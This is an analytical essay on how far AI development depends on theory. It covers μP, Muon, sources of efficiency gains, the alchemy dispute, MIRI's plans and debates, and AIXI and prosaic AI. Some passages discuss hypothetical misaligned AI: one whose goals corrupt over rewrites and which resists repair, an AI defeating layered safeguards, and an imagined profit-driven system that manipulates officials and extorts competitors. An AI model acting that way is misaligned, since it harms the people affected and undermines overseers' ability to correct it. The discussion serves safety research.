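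For a transformer trained with Adam, the rules are to divide the hidden layers' learning rate and the output layer's starting weights by the same factor by which the width grows. Going from a width of 256 to 4,096 divides both by 16. The standard setup would divide the output layer's starting weights by 4 and leave the hidden layers' learning rate unchanged. An engineer can search for good settings on the narrow model, then use the rules to adjust them for the wide one.

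Yang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. They searched for settings on a model 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters, and the search used 7% as much computing as training the large model once. The resulting large model beat the published 6.7-billion-parameter model on most of the tests and was comparable to the published 13-billion-parameter one. They admit the comparison is flawed, because their new model used a different form of attention from the baseline they had retrained, and they had to run it at higher numerical precision after training repeatedly broke down. A smaller experiment on translation gives a cleaner comparison. With equal computing budgets and 25 repetitions, searching on a quarter-width model gave a median score of 35.33, against 35.00 for searching on the full-size model. Copying the smaller model's settings without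 the scaling rules made training fail.

The theory predicts that the best settings stop changing once a network is wide enough. For the method to be useful, they have to stop changing well before performance stops improving, or there would be no reason to train the large model. The experiments show that they do, but the theory doesn't explain why, and Yang and colleagues couldn't either.

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan released in 2024, also draws partly on theory. It adjusts each matrix of weights as a whole and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate. You can derive this rule by asking which update reduces the error fastest for a given limit on how much the layer's output can change. But Jordan developed Muon while competing to train a small language model as quickly as possible, so measured training speed also shaped the design. Beren Millidge wrote in *Most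 Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (August 2025) that Muon was starting to catch on as a replacement for AdamW, the version of Adam behind Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had used Muon that summer for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, after adding a rule to stop attention scores from growing out of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't usually publish such details, so outsiders can't say how widely Muon is used. Muon has no general guarantee either, since it fails on Heilman and Mohanty's three-step cycle, as Adam does.

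### Where the efficiency gains came from

Knowing where each part came from doesn't tell us how much it mattered. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that between 2012 and 2023 better methods cut the computation language models needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to work out which improvements were responsible.

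Researchers started with a small modern transformer, swapped its components for older ones, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains together gave a predicted 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, but the measured gain was only 7.9-fold, so the small improvements evidently overlap. Even with generous allowances for changes the researchers hadn't tested, the total gain stayed under 100-fold.

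They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Extending the trend to the computing budgets of 2023 gave the figures below. The shares are based on the logarithms of the gains because the gains multiply.

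| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The weak point is the extension to larger scales. Anson Ho, who led the earlier estimate, objects in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale they are supposed to explain. He also concedes that his own estimate could be too fast by a large factor. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. They also ran no experiments on training data, which could account for part of the remaining factor of 6.5.

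In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han combined seven published model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public collections of text, and trained small models on the combinations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency, and better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Their score came from ten fairly easy tests, and small models may benefit more from clean data than large ones do. They warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered, because much of it made very large training runs possible. A study of efficiency at small scale doesn't measure whether a method keeps a large run from collapsing, so it probably undervalues work like μP.

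Hardly any of the large gains in either study came from a theory. The inventors of the transformer had good engineering reasons for it, mainly that it can process a whole text in parallel, but they had no theory to predict how its advantage would grow. Researchers found the better balance between model size and data by fitting curves to experiments, and they improved the data by filtering it in different ways and seeing which models did better. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that algorithms may favour large scale because developers were already increasing computation and looked for methods that suited it. If so, the pattern in Gundlach's results partly reflects where people searched.

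### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google accepted an award at NIPS, the main machine learning conference, for work he had done with Benjamin Recht ten years earlier. He told the audience that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, responded within days in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. He argued that engineers have almost always built things, such as the telescope, the steam engine and the aeroplane, before anyone understood them. He compared restricting a field to methods it can explain to searching for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

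Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht said they used "alchemy" to describe a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote that "Math for math's sake won't help". He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let newcomers see why things work. According to *Google AI Expert*, a news report on the dispute, he and several colleagues later proposed modest remedies: removing parts of an algorithm one at a time to see which of them matter, and running basic sanity checks. Shazeer's comparison of eight layers is close to what they asked for, but he still had no explanation for the results beyond "divine benevolence".

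Rahimi's stronger point was that alchemy is good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems that society depends on. LeCun's examples show that engineering can succeed without theory, but they don't rebut Rahimi's point because they leave out the harm done before the theory was developed.

### Steam engines and their boilers

LeCun is right about the order of events for steam, since engines were in use long before Carnot's theory. Carnot's limit on efficiency, in its modern form, is 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. With steam at 150°C and a condenser at 40°C, an engine can turn at most 26% of the heat into work. At 550°C the limit is 62%. The theory helped engineers see the value of higher temperatures and design machines that nobody had found by trial and error. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's theory in the 1890s,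 although his working engine was some way from the ideal.

Meanwhile, boilers exploded. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* blew up on the Mississippi, and more than a thousand people died. In 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58. By then thermodynamics was half a century old and in every engineering course. It hadn't stopped the explosions because it explains how heat becomes work, and a boiler bursts because its wall is too weak for the pressure. The calculation for that is a different one:

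stress in the wall = pressure × diameter ÷ (2 × thickness)

A boiler 1.2 metres across with 6-millimetre plates, running at seven times atmospheric pressure, has a stress of about 70 megapascals in its walls. Sound iron plate can take several times that, but a corroded plate or a bad seam may not. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia measured the strength of boiler iron. Over the following decades, governments and insurers introduced inspections, and engineers agreed on construction standards.

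The history of the steam engine supports LeCun on how capable machines get built, but it complicates both sides' arguments about safety. Mathematics helped make boilers safer when it was applied to the part that failed, rather than through a general theory of engines. Boilers also failed one at a time and left wreckage for people to study, which may not be true of a superintelligent system.

Theory sometimes comes before engineering. Physicists understood nuclear chain reactions before Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942. The team built it step by step, but they knew from theory what to measure and which value to watch for. As the reactor grew, they measured how strongly it multiplied neutrons, and they could predict when the reaction would sustain itself. The builders of language models measure loss just as carefully, but they have no theory that predicts at what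 loss a dangerous ability will appear.

Critics who call modern AI "non-mathematical" are right that its builders had no theory of intelligence. Even the parts derived from theory only concern how to adjust numbers. The critics are also mostly right that builders make their choices by experiment, though this is less true than in 2017 because engineers can now use μP to get some answers they once had to guess. The history of a model's components doesn't show whether anyone can explain how the finished model works inside, because training would produce billions of weights that nobody chose even if every component had come with a correct proof.

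## Whether a safe design could be worked out before capable AI arrived

If general AI can be built by trial and error, developers don't need a safe design to build it, and they may finish before anyone has worked one out. The third claim in the critics' argument is a prediction that safety theory will come too late. MIRI and its critics debated this in detail in 2013, before anyone had built a large language model. MIRI has since stopped expecting a safe design to be ready in time.

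### Two plans and their odds

In January 2013, shortly before the Singularity Institute (SI) became MIRI, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala wrote in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that the institute planned to develop a perfect theory of safe AI, then use it to build a working general AI before anyone else did. The institute was ahead on the theory because hardly anyone else was working on it. Fox and Sotala expected trouble at the second step, because a team willing to use any imperfect method that worked would build faster than one that had to prove its design safe.

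People at the institute had told Fox that they would have an advantage in building AI, too. They reasoned that safety can't be added afterwards, so safety research has to settle basic design questions, and the answers would save any builder a lot of effort. Fox and Sotala replied that even a perfect theory leaves most of the engineering undone. They pointed to AIXI, a mathematical definition of a perfect agent that would need unlimited computation. The researchers who tried to scale it down had produced only toy systems. An AI based on the institute's theory would also need shortcuts, which the safety proof wouldn't cover. The proof might also be wrong. A cryptographer wrote in the comments that a theorem in a major journal had turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it.

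Fox and Sotala then compared the two approaches with some illustrative numbers. Suppose the theory has a 10% chance of giving complete safety, while an imperfect safeguard for heuristic AI has a 40% chance of getting built and would then give a 40% chance of safety:

theory: 0.10 × 1.00 = 0.10

safeguard: 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16

The safeguard is the better choice as long as it offers more than a 25% chance of safety once it exists. If the two projects succeed or fail independently and there are enough people for both, pursuing both gives a chance of 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 0.24. Fox and Sotala recommended pursuing both. Their figure of 0.10 for the theory may be too high, because it has to include the chance of finishing in time. If theorists had a 10% chance of ever solving the problem, and a one-in-five chance of finishing in time if they did, the figure would drop to 0.02.

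Fox and Sotala thought the institute would be right to rely entirely on theory in one situation, a "hard takeoff", in which the first general AI improves itself so quickly that people have no time to correct anything. Imperfect safeguards would then be nearly worthless, and a small chance of a complete solution would be the best chance available. But they didn't think anyone could be sure of a hard takeoff, and they remarked that when people say 99% on intuition, it really means 70%. That correction can change which approach looks safer. If heuristic AI has a 99% chance of ending in disaster, it has a 1% chance of being safe, far below the theory's 10%. If the chance of disaster is 70%, its chance of being safe is 30%, three times the theory's.

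One commenter pointed out that safeguards won't help if the builders don't care enough to use them. This is a serious problem, but it also applies to a safety theory unless the theorists build the first general AI themselves. Someone from the institute conceded in the comments that its design probably wouldn't have a lead, and said the institute could also try to influence whoever was leading the field in 10 to 40 years.

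Fox and Sotala were right that builders using heuristics would pull ahead. They were thinking of projects such as OpenCog, which combined many components into a large, messy design, and didn't foresee that a fairly uniform neural network would do so much better.

### A billion chances to fail

Yudkowsky complained in the comments of "lots of strawmanning". He said he wasn't insisting on perfect safety. He objected to the 40% figure because, he said, he had seen many people propose safeguards that they thought had a 40% chance of working and that he knew had none.

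His main reason was that an AI able to rewrite itself might do so a billion times, and even a small risk of corrupting its goals in each rewrite would accumulate. If each rewrite independently has a probability p of corrupting the goals, the chance of getting through n rewrites without any corruption is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is very close to e^(−pn), so it depends on pn, the expected number of corruptions.

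| Risk per rewrite | Expected corruptions in a billion rewrites | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | about 5 × 10^−435 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 99.9% |

If each rewrite carries a one-in-a-million risk of corruption, the chance of avoiding corruption over a billion rewrites is about 5 × 10⁻⁴³⁵. Yudkowsky overstated the point when he wrote that any such risk adds up to a total probability of about 1 over a billion rewrites, since a risk of one in a trillion per rewrite adds up to only 0.1%. But engineers rarely get a risk that low by testing, because they would need trillions of trials to measure it.

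He proposed to avoid adding a new risk with each rewrite by having the AI accept only rewrites that come with a proof. A computer chip is almost perfectly deterministic, so if the method of checking proofs is correct, it will work correctly every time. The theory behind the proofs could still be mistaken, but that would be a single risk for the whole series of rewrites, however long.

Another commenter questioned the assumption that the risks are independent, since rewrites that all come from one design could share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the design has a flaw that corrupts goals in one rewrite in 100,000, and a 90% chance that it has no such flaw. The risk for the first rewrite is one in a million, the same as in the table's first row, but the chance of getting through a billion rewrites is now 90%. You can therefore predict almost nothing about the long run from the average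 risk of a single rewrite unless you also know whether the risks have a common cause.

A weaker form of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. He specified risks that are *conditionally* independent, meaning that they remain after you take the design into account, and a design with such a risk will fail about as he calculated. The calculation doesn't show how likely a heuristic design is to have such a risk. Experience could help us estimate that, provided that someone could tell a clean rewrite from a corrupted one. In the example above, ten clean rewrites would leave the 10% chance of a flaw almost unchanged, but a million would reduce it to about one in 200,000.

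Errors can also be temporary. A third objection in the comments was that a bug need not last through a billion changes without anyone, or the AI itself, finding and fixing it. Suppose one rewrite in a million corrupts the goals, and each later rewrite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of repairing the damage. Over a billion rewrites, the AI goes wrong about a thousand times, for about a thousand rewrites each time, and has the right goals 99.9% of the time. (That might not be good enough, depending on what it does in the other 0.1%.)

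The reply was that the bug might be in the part of the AI that looks for bugs. If one corruption in a thousand disables the repairs, permanent corruption happens at a rate of one in a billion, and the chance of avoiding it is back to 37%. For that chance to reach 99%, no more than one corruption in 100,000 can disable the repairs. There is also reason to expect worse odds, because an AI with the wrong goal would see a repair as a threat to that goal and use its intelligence to resist correction.

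The risk could also fall as the AI gets better at checking its own work. If the first rewrite has a 1% risk of going wrong and the risk halves each time, the risks add up to 2% over unlimited rewrites, and the chance of never going wrong is about 98%. If the risk falls more slowly, to a half of 1%, then a third, then a quarter, the risks add up to about 21% over a billion rewrites, and the chance that none goes wrong is about 81%. That chance approaches zero as the rewrites continue. In general, an AI has some chance of never going wrong over unlimited rewrites only if its risks add up to a finite total. One commenter noted that an AI content with a tiny constant risk might not spend any resources on reducing it further.

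The number of rewrites is also a guess. AI companies use their current models to help build the next ones, and people run tests in between. If each of twenty such generations had an independent 1% risk of corruption, there would be an 82% chance of avoiding it altogether. The remaining 18% is an alarming risk to take with everyone's future, but it is much smaller than the risk in the first row of the table. Yudkowsky's argument becomes much stronger if AI systems change themselves quickly without anyone checking, which is the hard takeoff that Fox and Sotala had already made an exception for.

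Independence came up again in an argument about using several layers of security. Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions will together miss only 0.1% if their failures are independent, but they could miss 10% if the same trick defeats all three. Supporters of layers assumed that the failures were at least partly independent, and a sceptic replied that an AI much smarter than people would find the single weak point. People on both sides assumed independence when it helped their argument and doubted it otherwise. Whether failures have a common cause depends on the particular system, and in 2013 there was no system to examine.

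### Building safety in from the ground up

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, met three sceptical outsiders: Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, the computer science graduate student Jacob Steinhardt, and the biophysicist Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. They discussed whether builders could add safety to an AI late in its development or had to design for it from the start.

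In the transcript that MIRI (2014) published, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of making a dangerous AI safe by giving its builders some results when they were about to finish it. They would have to have worked with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, compared this to autopilot software, for which engineers choose a different architecture than they would if it only had to work, because they need guarantees about how it will behave. He added that the easiest and fastest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms". (A kluge is a clumsy assembly of parts that happens to work.) He therefore agreed with Fox and Sotala that a safe architecture was unlikely to be the fastest to build.

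Steinhardt doubted that safety had to come first. He thought that the more technical work safety researchers do, the later in development builders can add the results. Building safety in from the start needs the least technical work but much more outreach, because someone has to persuade the builders to do it. This framing is useful because it replaces a question of principle with the question of whether good research or builders' attention is scarcer.

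Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe to put a general vision system into a carefully designed AI if Google had built the system by statistical learning and nobody understood exactly how it worked inside. Yudkowsky was "basically happy" with this if the vision system only produced information and didn't make decisions. He worried about parts that choose actions, and most of all about parts that choose how the AI will change itself, because a mistake there could permanently alter what the AI is for. He thought builders who started from a safe architecture would know where they could use whatever methods they liked. If they started with a conglomeration of methods, he thought they might be able to salvage pieces for a safe AI, but probably couldn't fit a safe architecture over the whole.

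Today's language models don't fit neatly into the distinction Yudkowsky drew. A network trained only to predict text is close to the kind of part he was happy with, but companies then use rewards to train the same weights to choose actions. The finished model has no separate part for knowledge that an engineer could move to a safer system. This is a bad design by Yudkowsky's standard. Steinhardt's standard implies that companies are adding safety very late and need a great deal of technical work to make up for it. Late training changes how models behave in everyday use, which counts in Steinhardt's favour, but nobody has been able to test it on a system more capable than its makers.

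According to MIRI's summary of the conversation, Steinhardt also thought logical approaches were unlikely to scale to human-level AI, and so far he has been right. He and Amodei expected that it wouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that answers questions. Yudkowsky thought a program's internal state is often opaque at first and becomes partly transparent only later, which is a good description of what happened with neural networks. Karnofsky wanted to leave many of the hardest problems until better AI tools could help, but Yudkowsky doubted there would be time.

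### How MIRI changed its plan

MIRI went on to try both ends of Steinhardt's scale. In 2016 Jessica Taylor and her MIRI colleagues published *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an agenda for making AI safe if it was built with methods like those already in use. Its research questions included how a system could notice that its training examples fit more than one interpretation of what people want, and how it could pursue a goal without causing large side effects. Taylor and another main contributor left in 2017, and MIRI largely stopped working on the agenda.

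By then MIRI had started on something more ambitious. In a November 2018 update, Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser, wrote that the institute was looking for new foundations for optimisation, as an alternative to gradient descent, that people could understand and align from the beginning. It would keep the results private by default. If the work had succeeded, builders could have made capable AI without the massive kluge. MIRI was again planning to build from the ground up, but this time the plan competed directly with the method that companies were rapidly scaling up.

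In December 2020 Soares reported that this work had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky still had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Because the work was secret, outsiders can't tell whether the ideas were bad or MIRI only ran out of time. *MIRI's 2024 End-of-Year Update* says the institute scaled back its ambitions for alignment research in 2021 and 2022 while it reconsidered its strategy.

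In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Its leaders thought it very unlikely that alignment researchers would make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction, and they had become more doubtful that their own technical work could succeed unless governments gave the field more time. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In a poll that autumn, the median estimate among MIRI researchers was nine years until general AI. Lisa Thiergart, who worked there, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was still what MIRI could do best in the longer term, and wanted more of it to support safety standards and regulation.

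In 2024 MIRI parted ways with its agent foundations team, whose members continued as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work producing significant results in time. MIRI had been the main advocate of developing theory first, but it had come to agree with Fox and Sotala that the theory was unlikely to be ready before capable AI arrived. Fox and Sotala wanted safeguards for heuristic AI, while MIRI wanted governments to stop companies from building it.

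Failing to produce a safe design before capable AI arrived doesn't show that the theory was worthless. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his own opinion, called the agent foundations team a "slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency. He called a later research push the right bet, though it had produced essentially nothing. Influencing discussions is a much lower standard than producing a safe design by a deadline, which the plan required.

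### "Grown, not crafted"

Yudkowsky and Soares put MIRI's new case to the public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). They claimed that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. One of their main reasons is that companies grow AI rather than craft it. Because gradient descent sets the weights, nobody decides in detail what the finished system will want. If it wants something slightly different from what people intended, its makers have no line of code they can correct.

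Yudkowsky and Soares limited their claim to current techniques and current understanding, and left open that people could build a safe superintelligence if they understood much more. In 2013 Yudkowsky had used nearly the same reasoning to argue that builders should start from a safe architecture. By 2025 the developers of the most capable AI had all chosen a different architecture, and he and Soares were using the reasoning to argue for stopping them.

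Clara Collier complained in *Asterisk Magazine* that the methods of AI had changed completely since 2008 while MIRI's story had stayed the same. She argued that growing an AI might make it safer than MIRI thinks, because the most capable systems learn from human writing, which contains human values and ways of thinking. MIRI usually answers that a network can learn to predict what a kind person would say without wanting what a kind person wants. That shows training on human text doesn't guarantee good values, but Collier only claimed that it might help. Experiments on trained networks are needed to find out how much it helps, because general arguments about superintelligence can't settle that.

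A similar complaint led to a long dispute in the fundraiser's comment section. A critic posting as Yarrow wrote that Yudkowsky had still favoured symbolic AI (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules) over deep learning in about 2015 or 2016, and had then switched his argument to deep learning without explaining why. Another commenter replied with a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky had already dismissed traditional symbolic AI, even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. Yarrow said the evidence was in an old Facebook discussion. On 18 January 2026, after finding the Facebook comments, Yarrow added a correction saying that the recollection had got important details wrong and readers should treat it as unreliable.

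So the part about symbolic AI has little support. Yudkowsky also openly acknowledged his mistake about neural networks. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 had gone further than he thought this kind of system would, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong.

Sabien replied in *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that the choice between symbolic AI and deep learning had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's view, though he said he couldn't speak for Yudkowsky. As he understood it, what matters is how powerful a system is and whether anyone can specify its goals, and deep learning makes the goals harder to specify. As an analogy, he said that you can't predict which moves the chess program Stockfish will make against you, but you can be confident that it will win.

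Another commenter objected that Sabien was defending the modest claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, while MIRI had published the much stronger claim that it would kill everyone. The commenter argued that other outcomes are possible. For example, an AI might make a deal with people, or it might not care about anything and work as a tool. Ruling these out would require knowing how the actual systems work. In the chess analogy, people are confident in Stockfish because it has already won a great many games, but there is no comparable record for superintelligence.

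Sabien is right about the warning, which Yudkowsky had applied to AI of almost any design, including AI that nobody understood. But MIRI also had a plan, which required time to develop a theory and builders who would choose an architecture to suit it. The success of neural networks took away both. Someone who foresaw that success in 2013 could have believed everything Yudkowsky said about the danger and still put more effort into making trained networks safer or slowing their development.

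### Slowing down to gain time

A slowdown would give theorists more time. By autumn 2026 MIRI was no longer the only prominent organisation asking for one. Its updates from that autumn mention calls for a possible industry slowdown from the heads of AI companies and over a thousand employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei, by then the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026), Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. That step allows evaluators to tell the public how fast a company is moving, but it doesn't slow the company down.

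In the 2013 conversation, Amodei and Karnofsky thought it would be relatively easy to rally people to take useful action on safety, while Yudkowsky thought it would be hard. Each side has been partly right. Many people inside the industry now support a slowdown in principle, but that support took 13 years and some serious incidents to develop, and the companies are still competing.

How much a slowdown helps depends on what people want the time for. Suppose theorists need another 20 years to work out a safe design and general AI is five years away. A one-year pause would leave them 14 years short. They would finish in time only if AI progress ran at a quarter of its current speed throughout. Nobody knows the real numbers, but MIRI worked on agent foundations for more than a decade without getting close to a complete design, so a short pause is unlikely to give theorists enough time. A year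 could help people who are testing existing models or improving security much more, since they already know what they would do with it.

This helps explain why MIRI wants an international halt and doesn't think slower progress is enough. Its strategy called for the halt to last until people's knowledge, and their justified confidence in that knowledge, had drastically changed. Soares and Yudkowsky don't think people at today's level of intelligence should attempt alignment. They would use the halt to enhance human intelligence, then have the smarter people work on the problem.

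One objection to a halt is that a company or country that stops alone gives up its lead to others who may be less careful. MIRI accepts this, and its governance team has drafted an international agreement and studied how governments could monitor the chips that train AI. Another objection is that algorithms would keep improving and chips would keep getting cheaper during a halt on large training runs, so progress could jump when the halt ended. An agreement could also restrict research, but research is much harder to monitor than data centres.

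A halt also needs a condition for ending, and MIRI's doesn't specify what people would have to know or how they would show that they knew it. Formal safety theory could be useful here even if it never produces a design, because governments would know what they were waiting for if they had a precise statement of what makes an AI safe. Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2014 that researchers could state the problem before capable AI existed.

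Very little of the money now going to MIRI is likely to pay for that work. MIRI (2025) says technical research was its main focus until about 2022, and its fundraising page on the Effective Altruism Forum mentions only a small amount of in-house alignment research since then. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that it raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and then received $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

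Individuals and very small groups now do most of the continuing research in agent foundations. Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, and John Wentworth studies whether different minds tend to form the same concepts. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, has supported both. Since 2024, a conference called ILIAD has brought together people who do mathematical work on alignment.

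Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, still studies when an agent should trust a changed version of itself, which is close to the problem Yudkowsky raised in 2013. His *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes two papers for ILIAD. In the 2024 paper, self-modification was a special kind of action whose effects the agent knew for certain. In the 2025 paper, any action might disrupt the agent's reasoning, and the agent has to estimate how likely that is. This is closer to how real machines work, since an ordinary action such as running an unfamiliar program can damage the system that takes it. Grants and donations paid for his work in 2025 and 2026, and he is asking for donations for 2027 on the crowdfunding site Manifund.

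## Whether theories of ideal reasoning describe trained networks

A theory that comes too late to guide the design of AI can still help if it describes the machines other people have built. The critics' second claim is that theories of ideal reasoning don't describe trained networks. For years people argued about this mostly by analogy, to physics on one side and biology on the other. More recently, they have been able to test parts of the claim on language models.

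### AIXI and highly reliable agent design

The theories come from highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the part of agent foundations that seeks a complete, principled account of how an AI should reason and decide. *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (Dewey, 2017) lists its main topics. An AI needs a way to form beliefs about a world that contains the AI itself. It needs to make good decisions when other agents can predict it or are copies of it. It has to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out (logical uncertainty). And it has to judge whether to trust a more capable successor when it can't check all of the successor's steps. MIRI hoped to combine the answers into a description of a whole AI, ignoring efficiency, and ideally to explain why no other description would do.

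The closest thing to a finished example is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. An AIXI agent acts, receives an observation and a reward, and acts again. All it assumes about its world is that some computer program generates it. It considers every possible program, discards those that disagree with what it has observed so far, and gives each of the others a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

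weight of a program = 2^(−length in bits)

A plan, in this setting, is a rule for what to do after every possible series of observations. AIXI gives each plan a value:

value of a plan = sum over the remaining programs of (weight × total reward the plan would earn in that program)

AIXI then takes the first action of the plan with the highest value. Suppose only two programs are left, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits long, with weights of 1/8 and 1/32. Plan A earns a reward of 1 in the first program and nothing in the second, so its value is 0.125. Plan B earns nothing in the first and 5 in the second, so its value is about 0.156. AIXI chooses plan B even though it considers the first program four times as likely. If its next observation contradicts the second program, it switches to whatever is best in the first.

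Nobody can run this procedure. There are infinitely many programs, and some run forever without producing the next observation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all the programs that never finish, so a faster computer wouldn't solve the problem. Hutter also defined a version limited to programs up to a fixed length and running time, but there are about 10^90 programs of just 300 bits (less than 40 characters of text), which is too many to run.

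AIXI has another defect that unlimited computation wouldn't fix. It reasons as if it were outside the world, sending in actions and getting back observations, so it can't represent the possibility that something in the world will damage the machine it runs on. MIRI wanted a theory without this defect. Dewey, who led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, agreed with MIRI about most of AIXI's defects, but he doubted that a better version would help anyone build a safe AI.

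### Reasoning that nobody wrote

In 2017, Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, set out the case for HRAD by distinguishing two kinds of reasoning. Top-level reasoning is reasoning that a system's designers understand. Subsystem reasoning arises inside a part that the top level produced, and by default the designers don't understand it.

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, has both top-level and subsystem reasoning. At the top level, it searches possible sequences of moves, plays games against itself, and uses gradient descent to adjust its networks. Its designers wrote these procedures and could explain them. The networks suggest promising moves and estimate who is winning, and whatever they do to arrive at a suggestion is subsystem reasoning. Taylor thought the top level still explained most of AlphaGo's success.

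Her argument for HRAD has five steps:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide how things go for the world will be good at predicting consequences and making long-term plans.
2. If AI development continues in its usual way, this ability won't be in the top-level reasoning.
3. So it will be in a subsystem that the designers don't understand.
4. Planning that arises in a subsystem will probably come with a more or less random goal, which won't match what people want.
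5. So the first such systems will pursue the wrong goals, with catastrophic results.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose conversation with Taylor led to her essay, doubted the first step most. He expected the first decisive systems to plan well only in certain domains, as AlphaGo does in Go. He was torn about the fourth step. He first thought training would push a subsystem towards reasonable goals, but one of Taylor's examples made him less sure. With enough computation, some of the programs that AIXI considers would contain intelligent beings. These beings might predict AIXI's observations accurately for a while to gain weight in its predictions, then use that influence for their own ends. If this can happen inside AIXI, which is a mathematical ideal, a clean formula for the top level isn't enough to keep unwanted planners out of the subsystems.

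The second and third steps describe today's language models well. Predicting the next token and reinforcing successful answers don't involve planning, so a model that plans is using subsystem reasoning. Taylor's distinction doesn't quite cover models that write out their reasoning before answering. Nobody programmed that reasoning, but people can read it. However, the written steps may not match the calculation that produced the answer.

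The fourth step is harder to judge. Networks that learn from human writing don't get their goals at random from all possible goals, but their goals could still differ from what the makers intended. Taylor's argument requires only that they differ in a way that matters.

Taylor thought MIRI believed that good reasoning has a simple core that matters for making AI capable. Nate Soares replied in the comments that he wasn't relying on this. He expected that people could build highly capable systems without understanding good reasoning, and he worried that such systems would be much harder to align. He thought people who did understand it could design an AI whose reasoning happened "in transparent boxes rather than black boxes". He wrote that he would be "less worried by a decent margin" if he thought capable AI required this understanding.

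If building general AI required understanding how to reason well, anyone who built it would already have the understanding that safety requires. So Soares, like MIRI's 2014 agenda, accepts the critics' first claim and rejects their fourth, that the theory is of little use for safety. The rest of the dispute is about whether the theory can be achieved and applied, which the need for it doesn't settle.

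### Christiano and prosaic AI

Paul Christiano, who had worked on several agent foundations papers, argued in November 2016 that safety researchers should concentrate on "prosaic AI", meaning general AI built from known techniques, with no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that people would build it at more than 10% and thought it could happen within 10 to 20 years.

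Christiano agreed with MIRI that nobody would know how to align such a system. He imagined a company run by a reinforcement learning system trained to maximise profit. The system might make cheaper products, but it might also manipulate officials and extort competitors, and the owners would have no way to train it to pursue their real interests. He disagreed with MIRI about where to look for a solution. He thought the AI techniques already existed in outline, so researchers could start on the problem at once. Even if the eventual AI needed a new idea, it would probably still use many of them.

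Some people at MIRI thought aligning prosaic AI was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that nobody should be confident about this, because it is a claim about every solution anyone might ever think of. Strong evidence that it was infeasible would also be useful, because it would show the world that companies couldn't quickly solve alignment after building general AI, and that people would have to coordinate to prevent a catastrophe.

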